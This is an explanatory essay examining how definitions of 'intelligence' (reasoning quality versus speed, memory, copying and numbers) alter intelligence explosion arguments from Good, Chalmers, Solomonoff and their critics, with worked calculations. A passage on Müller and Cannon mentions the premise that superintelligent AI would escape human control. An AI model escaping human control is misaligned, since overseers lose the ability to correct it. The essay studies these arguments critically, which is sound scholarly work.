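# How definitions of intelligence change the conclusions of intelligence explosion arguments

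## The intelligence explosion argument and its key terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each system builds a more capable successor. The name and the standard argument come from the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that leading AI companies increasingly talk about using an AI system to do more and more of the work of building its successor.

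Whether the argument succeeds depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means at each step. A machine might outdo people because it reasons better, or because it reasons equally well but much faster, and these two advantages support different conclusions.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good's paragraph breaks down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
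2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good adds that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Ord points out that Good only implies the repetition that drives the explosion, in which each machine builds the next.

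The first half of the argument is true by definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity is a better machine designer than anyone. The definition does not answer the hard questions of how such a machine would come about and how much better its successor would be.

Good's view of how the machine would arise was a guess about costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, double the money would "fairly probably" buy an ultraintelligent one. He had made a similar guess in an earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Going from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a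 human baby would multiply the expense many times, but a further small percentage would reach "the baby Newton and better". Good gave no calculation for either figure. In a note to the 1962 essay, he raised a reason for doubt: a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. However, he found other explanations for the limits of human brains more acceptable. He guessed 1978 as the date in the essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, but none had been built by either date.

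Even if every machine designs a better successor, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the previous one. Even if the chain continues forever, no machine will exceed the starting point by more than twice the first improvement.

The word "explosion" has also been applied to different things. In 1962 Good predicted an "explosive development in science", explaining that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before in any science. By 1965 he was predicting an explosion in intelligence. Science could conceivably speed up this much without an explosion in intelligence, if machines of fixed ability did a great deal of research.

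### One person or a whole research community

Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time. Good also uses an individual as the unit when estimating the machine's economic value. He takes an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and values an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million Keyneses.

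But no single person builds an advanced AI system. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord contrasts an older picture of machines improving machines, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with today's version. In the older picture, a single program keeps rewriting its own source code. In today's, thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, with AI taking on coding and simple experiments first and perhaps more of the research later.

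For an intelligence explosion to continue, a machine must be able to design something better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the usual argument that, because people designed the machine and it is a better designer than people, it can improve on the best that people can design, including itself. The inference fails if "people" means individuals, because a community designed the machine, and a machine that is a better designer than every member of a community may still fall short of what they achieve together.

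Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, describing an explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". A machine that met this standard would certainly be a better designer than its makers. It would also be much harder to build than one that outperforms any single person, so evidence that machines will soon surpass any individual is not evidence that they will soon surpass humanity as a whole.

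Enough linked machines could plausibly outperform a research community. Good thought they would have an advantage over human committees, which have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech". He observed in his 1962 essay that, with tight enough communication, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. This advantage relies on numbers and fast communication, so any one machine in the group might still reason no better than a person.

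### Neighbouring terms

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI does some or all of the work of making better AI. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops that quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, and it can be dangerous even then. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about its course, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

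Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom", in the field's slang), and their exchange was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A sudden increase in computing power could also produce a fast takeoff, even without self-improvement.

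Human-level AI is AI that matches people at cognitive work, but uses of the term differ on which people, which work, and at what cost or speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is capable across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ord reports a common feeling that AGI will require roughly human performance on most of the capabilities researchers test, though some disagree. One mistake Ord lists in the interview is using the same words to forecast very different things.

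Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, a standard that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word "virtually" allows exceptions that Good's definition of ultraintelligence does not. If machine design were one of them, a superintelligence would not necessarily be better than people at designing machines, and that step of Good's argument would need separate evidence.

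Ord also warns against conflating intelligence with capability. The interview compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate applying for entry-level jobs, because it has more raw intelligence than any human but no practical experience. Running a large company may take knowledge that comes only with years of experience. By Good's definition, this system is not yet ultraintelligent, since running a company is an intellectual activity. If intelligence is defined as raw reasoning or speed of learning, the system might already be far above every human.

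### Rankings and numbers

Some claims about intelligence, such as that one machine is more intelligent than another, require only a ranking. The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially requires a scale on which "twice as intelligent" means something, because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. A ranking doesn't provide such a scale, just as the finishing order of a race can't show that the winner was twice as fast as the runner-up unless someone also timed them.

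Even a ranking requires some agreement on how to weight different capabilities. Good's definition avoids this problem when comparing a machine with people, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity ranks first under any weighting. The definition is less helpful for comparing each machine in a chain of successors with the next, since one may write better code while the other chooses better experiments.

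Suppose everyone did agree on the ranking. Ord argues that there would still be a second and much less widely recognised problem, which is how to assign numbers to the systems in it. Chess shows the difficulty well. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and an Elo score is just the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's "strength". The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, and 400 Elo points correspond to odds of ten to one. Take a program that improves by 400 points every few years:

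| | Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Strength, relative to the start | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The top row grows linearly and the bottom row exponentially, though both describe the same program playing the same games. If a measure A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, and B = log A, then dB/dt = k, so B grows linearly. The choice of scale can even turn increasing returns into diminishing ones. Ord doubts that there is much agreement on which scale is the natural one, or even that there is always a correct answer.

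This does not make every claim about growth arbitrary. A forecast of unbounded growth in finite time holds for both A and its logarithm, because if A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can make the same growth finite. A system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite on the day it stops making them, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Both measures describe the same improvement, and neither implies that the system has become good at anything outside the test.

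Good's argument mostly requires only that we can rank machines by intelligence. We can call one machine "even better" than another without knowing how much better it is. But "far surpass" and "left far behind" refer to the size of the difference, and "explosion" refers to how fast intelligence increases. The conclusion therefore requires a more informative measure of intelligence than the intermediate step, in which machines design better machines.

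### Speed, memory and other machine attributes

Machines have, or could have, several advantages that come from running on computers and are distinct from how well they reason:

- Speed is how quickly a system gets through a given piece of thinking. Good expected computer pulses to outpace those of the brain by a factor of perhaps a million, though he thought the brain did so much in parallel that a rival machine would probably have to as well.
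- Working memory is the amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once.
- Storage is how much a system retains over the long term. Good reckoned that no one can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that machines of the 1960s could already store that many. Recalling the right one was the harder problem.
- Copying means running the same system many times over, at far less cost than training another human expert.
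- Reliability is freedom from faults and slips. Neurons are not fully reliable, so Good supposed that the brain compensates with redundancy, and that a machine with dependable parts might need fewer operations to do the same work.

Good was not consistent about whether any of this counts as intelligence. In his 1962 essay, he considers the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, so that machines would have only "a modicum of intelligence" combined with "an immense store". Such machines would still transform research, but an explosive development would have to come mainly from specially bred human geniuses. Here he treats memory as separate from intelligence and unable to replace it. Yet in the same essay he allows that a machine could "improve itself" simply by becoming larger.

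The argument changes depending on whether speed counts as part of intelligence. Suppose a machine reasons exactly as well as a good engineer but runs a thousand times faster. If speed is part of intelligence, the machine is already far above the human level, and going from human-level to superhuman AI requires only faster chips. But the machine would produce only a lot of good engineering very quickly, with no ideas that a good engineer could not have had. If speed is separate from intelligence, as Chalmers treats it, the machine is still at the human level. The argument then has to show separately that the machine can build a better reasoner, though if it can, its speed would shorten the wait.

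Either convention is defensible, but switching between them is a mistake. An example is citing a machine's speed to show that it is superintelligent, then citing the same speed again as a reason to expect this superintelligence to improve unusually fast.

### Equivocation and a test for it

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that premises true in different senses seem to support the conclusion. Texas State University's *Equivocation* gives this example: noisy children are a real headache, and two aspirin will make a headache go away, so two aspirin will make noisy children go away. The premises are both true only if "headache" means a nuisance in the first and a pain in the head in the second. If it has the same meaning in both, one of them is false. According to the Fallacy Files website, a related pattern is typical: the argument is invalid on one reading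 of the word and has a false premise on the other.

A word can be unspecific without being equivocal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes signs with several legitimate interpretations from cases where a speaker has only left out details. The term "human-level AI" is often only unspecific, and an author can fix that by adding details. Equivocation is worse because an argument that relies on it fails once the details are filled in.

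Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge against a related argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the premise about losing control is true of general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have or more of it, while the premise about goals is true only of skill at reaching given goals. Their method, which is useful whether or not they are right about this argument, is to label each use of "intelligence", then keep to one sense and check whether both premises are still true. Häggström (2021) replies that the argument does survive.

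A reader can test any version of the intelligence explosion argument by asking which sense of "intelligence" or "human level" makes each premise plausible. If the answers differ, the reader can pick one sense, restate every premise and the conclusion in it, and see how much of the argument still holds.

The conclusion of Good's own argument depends on what intelligence means. If it includes speed and numbers, a large group of fast machines might well out-design the community that built them. The explosion would then be a vast rise in the amount of design work, which may or may not produce machines that understand things people cannot. If intelligence means only quality of reasoning, the conclusion is the dramatic one most readers have in mind, but it requires a machine that out-designs a whole research community by reasoning better. Good offers little more than the guess about doubling the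 cost to support the prospect of building such a machine.

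## Chalmers's version, which separates intelligence from speed

Good left it unclear whether making a machine faster also makes it more intelligent. In his 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers stipulates that it does not, provided nothing else relevant about the machine changes. He then restates the intelligence explosion argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

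### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument has one premise for reaching each level:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
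2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Lacking that capacity is not a defeater, so if AI+ systems could not design anything better than themselves, the amplification premise would be false.

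Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument requires a view on machine consciousness, because Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by how a system behaves or is disposed to behave.

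The extension premise is based on the fact that engineers usually improve a technology soon after inventing it. They can do the same with AI if they create it by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, but ordinary human reproduction does not. Brain emulation on its own does not either, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent.

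The amplification premise, that AI just above the best human will lead to AI++, is the intelligence explosion proper. To justify such an enormous increase, Chalmers relies on Good's idea that better designers build better designers.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls the crucial assumption behind the amplification premise a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best human designer scores 100 and the best machine people can build scores 110. That machine is a 10% better designer, so it can build a machine 10% better than itself, which scores 121, and the next scores 133. After 49 generations the score passes 10,000, a hundred times the human designer's.

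Chalmers also describes how this could fail. Perhaps a 10% gain in one generation allows only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The scores would run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, and the total improvement would be

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214.

No machine in this endless chain is more than about 21% above the starting point. The chain would include AI+ but, on any ordinary understanding of the scale, no AI++.

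Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by its generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. The argument therefore depends on how steeply returns diminish, not just on whether they do.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases in intelligence may converge to a limit. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by defining each machine in the chain as exceeding its creator by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but the definition does not guarantee that such a machine will exist at each step. Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is the key issue and says he was mildly disappointed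 that none of the commentaries focused on it.

In the same reply, Chalmers retells a parody that shows why the thesis needs evidence. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to produce a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10% better won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Designing machines may well differ from teaching people, who are all limited to a human brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

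### The speed explosion

A speed explosion is a runaway rise in computing speed, and it need not involve better reasoning. Chalmers quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work of designing chips. They double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new chips, they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and the total is

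2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Four years after machines match human researchers, speed becomes infinite. Each generation has still done two years of thinking by its own clock.

Hanson (1996) objected in a mailing list reply to Yudkowsky that "computer power does not equal smartness", and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not a plausible scenario, partly because it included increases in speed but not in intelligence. He still thought it useful as a minimal case, since even this much feedback would mean that progress no longer happened on a human timescale.

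The argument assumes that chips improve in proportion to how fast their designers think, which is doubtful. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, and thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall to the 1998 level. His example concerns the engineers' tools, not their brains, but fast thinkers would also have to wait for things. If three months of every two-year cycle went to building factories and testing chips, at a pace that thinking could not change, no cycle could be shorter than three months. Speed would then never become infinite, though it would eventually grow about sixteenfold a year.

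Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's model is mainly about the quantity of research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets c be the size of the computer science community, with machines counted as members, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

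In the first equation, R is the rate of spending, and the same money adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to match the whole human community. At that rate, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending, this takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth, about 21.

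Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100, which he compared to a century of science in a single year. No member of this community has to reason better than a human scientist. He suggested in an afterthought that one large machine would be far more productive than separate scientists with the same total capacity, because its parts could communicate much better, but the equations don't include this.

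### Whether it happens and how soon

An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each occur without the other, as Chalmers says, though they work well together. His example is a machine that takes two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Varying the two assumptions separately shows what each contributes:

| | Speed stays constant | Speed doubles each generation |
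|---|---|---|
| Every gain is 10% | 100 times the starting intelligence after 98 years | 100 times the starting intelligence in under 4 years |
| Gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | Never more than about 21% above the start | Never more than about 21% above the start |

Whether there will be AI++ at all depends on the proportionality thesis. If each gain in intelligence is half the previous one, extra speed only brings the machines to the same ceiling sooner. To argue that AI++ will come soon after AI+, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. This is consistent with his stipulation, since speed can shorten the wait without counting as intelligence. But someone could accept the proportionality thesis, doubt that faster hardware would shorten the design cycle very much, and conclude that AI++ will come but not within decades.

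How interesting the conclusion is depends a good deal on when AI++ would arrive. Hanson called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and cultures develop too, so intelligence will reach any level eventually. Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring time. At that rate, 300 years would add 90 IQ points, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

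In one passage of the 2012 reply, Chalmers seems to count speed as intelligence again. He argues that even if human reasoning is close to the best possible, speed and numbers alone might produce a system "very close to AI++". He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which means working about 160 million times faster. Such a being, he says, would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice. Under the 2010 stipulation, this speed doesn't make the being more intelligent, so although it would certainly transform the world, it would do so through a speed explosion.

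### Speeding up an agent and its world

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, one of the commentaries, illustrates Chalmers's stipulation most clearly. He imagines a virtual world inhabited by intelligent programs, where more computing power speeds everything up uniformly. The inhabitants notice no change in their own world, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can see the real world, the people there appear to slow down but not to become less clever. Outside observers see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them. If computing power grew fast enough, the inhabitants would live through an infinite future in a finite stretch of calendar time without the speedup making them any more intelligent.

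The distinction is less clear when only the agent or only its surroundings speed up. An agent that runs faster than its surroundings has longer to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. Speeding up the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the agent down, because the agent then has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. Many AI algorithms also produce better answers with more computing power. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are not easy to separate clearly.

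This creates a difficulty for Chalmers, who measures intelligence by behaviour. A chess program that runs ten times faster will make better moves if its opponent's clock runs at the old speed. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on whether the test allows equal time or equal computation. Chalmers grants that Hutter is right about the boundary between speed and intelligence. He suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, which seems easier, and then stipulating which counts as an increase in intelligence.

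Hutter also points out that an agent much faster than its surroundings is short of information, and that there may be a limit to what it can do by thinking harder about the little it has. To an AI doing research at a thousand times the speed of human thought, a one-week experiment would seem to last about 19 years.

### Rescaling the measure

Chalmers admits that the argument depends on how we assign numbers to intelligence. If it succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose the best human scores 1 and machine scores grow by 10% each generation without limit. If we replace every score s with s/(1 + s), the ranking of all systems stays the same, but the best human now scores 0.5 and no machine ever reaches 1, so no machine is ever twice as intelligent as the best human on the new measure.

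Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions, so that the conclusion means what people take it to mean. This excludes some strange scales but still allows many others. Even a machine as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse is ambiguous. If the mouse scores 1 and the human 100, the machine could have the same lead in points, at 199, or the same ratio, at 10,000. Starting from 100 and gaining 10% per generation, it takes 8 generations to reach 199 and 49 to reach 10,000.

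### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Some researchers doubt that there is any single property that deserves the name "intelligence". Chalmers therefore gives a version that replaces it with two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

- G is self-amplifying, so that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
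- H is a capacity we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.

Absent defeaters, G will then explode and H with it. In the original argument, intelligence plays both parts.

The formal statement is stricter about G than about H. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x is able to create. Whenever system a has more G than system b, the argument requires that

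G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

This condition concerns ratios, so the problem of rescaling remains. The link to H is much looser, requiring only that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to ensure it. This doesn't guarantee that H rises explosively. If H goes up by one point each time G doubles, steady gains of 10% in G per generation add one point of H about every seven generations. H then grows without limit, but at a constant pace.

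Chalmers's own example of G is programming ability. This example looks more promising now than it did in 2010, since AI already helps to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But if "programming ability" means skill at writing software to a given specification, AI systems that help to write code are evidence that people can create a lot of it. It is much less clear that this skill amplifies itself, because building a better AI programmer also takes good ideas about what to try, suitable training data and a lot of computing power. If the term instead covers everything that goes into designing better AI programmers, self-amplification is far more plausible, but success at writing code no longer shows that people can build systems with more of this ability than they have themselves.

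Following Yudkowsky, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a system that gets better at its tasks and one that expands its own capacity to improve. Only the second kind of progress is evidence that G is self-amplifying.

Even if programming ability exploded, the result might be only a series of extraordinary programmers. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, because an increase in G may not increase another ability H, such as the ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. He offers two reasons for optimism. The correlation needs to hold only within some type of system that we can build, and G needs to correlate only with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer who knows no chemistry might still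 be able to build a program that is excellent at chemistry. Chalmers leaves open how strong these correlations are, but suspects that enough of them will hold to make an explosion interesting.

Chalmers responded similarly to doubts about measurement in his 2012 reply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That would make it a good choice for H, but it doesn't show that the quantity is self-amplifying. Some critics hold that intelligence is really a matter of understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument works just as well for understanding, since systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with even greater understanding. This claim applies the proportionality thesis to understanding, and the thesis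 needs separate support for each new quantity.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad wants anyone who predicts runaway growth to specify what is growing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the quantity to be general intelligence and, for the sake of argument, mostly grants that the concept makes sense. But he objects to the claim that this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence.

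The most direct objection to the proportionality thesis is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Likewise, a machine that is 10% better at design may face a problem that has become more than 10% harder. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself. A growing number of artificial researchers might make up for it, and modern growth equations can represent this possibility.

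Bottlenecks mainly weaken the claim that AI++ will come soon. If engineers can't shorten the steps that take up a tenth of a process's time, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Building factories and generating electricity may be steps of this kind. Physical constraints are also an obstacle, since chips can overheat and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

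Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what sense of "intelligence" could make this true while still supporting the argument. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

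The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because they are measured in Elo points. The same gains are exponential when converted to playing strength, so Thorstad's challenge to produce a measure that grows exponentially is easy to meet for these games. Playing strength may be no better than Elo as a measure of intelligence, and the other three tasks do not use Elo. But Thorstad's evidence, like the argument he criticises, depends partly on the choice of scale.

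Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is more damaging. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in their design capacities was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also accuses Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. Restating the example purely in terms of design capacity doesn't solve the problem, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

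The equivocation is only in the example, however, because the proportionality thesis openly links two different capacities. Chalmers also allows that the thesis may hold only for some types of system and for a limited number of generations, provided these are enough to reach superintelligence. Thorstad's objections leave this more modest thesis without much support, but they do not show that it is false.

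Another way to answer Thorstad is to define the hypothesis by a quantity other than intelligence. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a philosophical defence against recent critics, takes the hypothesis to be that technology will progress rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This could happen without AI++ if machines no more intelligent than people did a great deal of research.

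## Human-level AI with machine speed, memory and copying

Machines that reason no better than people could still transform research if they were fast and numerous enough. One influential version of the intelligence explosion argument relies on this possibility, starting with AI that matches people and then adding the advantages of running on a computer. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue this way in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), written at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

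### Intelligence as efficient optimization

Muehlhauser and Salamon use "AI" for systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Their definition of intelligence is Yudkowsky's: efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization is the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes, as a chess program steers a game towards a win. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from specialists such as bees and beavers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of an engineer who looks at a hive and a dam, then designs a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" brings in cost. As a rough formula:

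intelligence = optimization power / resources used.

Muehlhauser and Salamon list seven advantages that a machine mind could have over a human one:

- More computing power, since a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull.
- Faster internal communication, since signals travel along human nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less.
- Longer chains of reasoning steps in a given time, since neurons fire slowly.
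- Duplicability, because copying software is easy.
- Editability, because programmers or the machine itself can change its code and test the result.
- Goal coordination, because a "copy clan" with shared goals avoids some of the conflicts that hold back human groups.
- Better rationality, meaning freedom from some human biases.

The first advantage, computing power, doesn't fit the definition because it is itself a resource. Adding it raises both optimization power and the resources that optimization power is divided by, as a reader pointed out in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose ten times the hardware gives a system three times the optimization power. By the formula, its intelligence has fallen by 70%, though it can now do far more. Another reader noted that bacteria might be smarter than people by this definition, since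 they accomplish little but use very few resources.

The second reader suggested repairing the definition by comparing only agents that have the same set of actions available. A bigger brain then makes an agent more intelligent, but more money doesn't, because it only widens the choice of actions. Extra processors can also make a machine more intelligent on this definition, and so can speed when the environment keeps changing while the machine computes, although Chalmers deliberately excluded speed. On either definition, the list of advantages supports the claim that machines could achieve far more than people, but it supports the claim that they would be far more intelligent mainly on the repaired one.

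### A higher standard for "human-level"

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel start with a more capable machine. Their "human-level" AGI has to understand its own design and compete with the best human researchers. An AI that could only run a household would not qualify, because it might be useless in an AI laboratory. They date the explosion from when a "sufficiently well qualified AGI turns up for work" at such a laboratory.

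Including machine speed, memory and copying in the definition of human-level AI makes the step from there to an explosion easier to defend, but it makes human-level AI harder to reach. A forecast that AI will soon match a typical office worker isn't evidence that their kind of AGI will arrive soon. They accept this, and don't address when or whether anyone will build it.

They are less clear about the end point. They write 1H for human-level general intelligence and count a rise to 100H or 1,000H as an explosion. In one place, 1,000H means making discoveries a thousand times faster than people do. In another, they say an explosion could produce machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice or cockroaches. These are different conclusions, since a mouse whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still not discover relativity.

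The arguments mostly support the first. Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish faster thinking from greater "depth of thought", and say that depth is harder to improve and may have limits nobody understands. They answer the objection that AI software may be too complex for an AI to improve by saying that the AI could leave the software alone and build faster hardware. They add that "we can always fall back to arguments based on clock speed". Their illustration of 1,000H is an AI that goes from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first thought experiment to special relativity, which would take just under four days at a thousand times the speed. That is close enough to one day, but it requires a machine that already reasons like Einstein.

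### From parity to parity with extras

An argument can shift very quickly from one sense of "human-level" to another. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding summarises a common argument that he criticises. It defines AGI as a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human, and concludes that once such machines take over the design of their successors, human slowness no longer holds back progress. The definition concerns how well the machine does each task, but the conclusion also requires it to be fast.

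The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* makes the additions more openly. It predicts that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task, including AI research, and adds that an automated researcher could also work around the clock and probably copy itself. Adding these abilities is fine as long as the author gives reasons to expect them.

Adding speed, memory and copying to a machine's human-level ability is a mistake if the machine needed them to reach that level. Suppose a mathematician usually finds a certain kind of proof on the first serious attempt, while a machine needs a hundred attempts but makes them a hundred times faster. In an hour they find about the same number of proofs, so the machine looks human-level. Saying that it is also a hundred times faster would count its speed twice, because at the mathematician's pace it would be a hundred times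 less productive. The same can happen with memory or copies. If a team of a thousand AI agents matches one good researcher, counting each agent as a good researcher would overstate the team's ability a thousandfold.

### How much faster would research go?

To isolate the effect of speed, suppose an AI reasons exactly as well as a human researcher. Suppose also that a human spends half of a research project thinking and the other half waiting for experiments, computer runs and deliveries. If the AI thinks ten times faster and the waiting time stays the same, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times faster. If the AI thinks a hundred times faster, research goes just under twice as fast.

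In general, if thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The share matters more than the speed:

| Thinking speed | Thinking is 50% of the time | Thinking is 90% | Thinking is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.0 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
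| Instant | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

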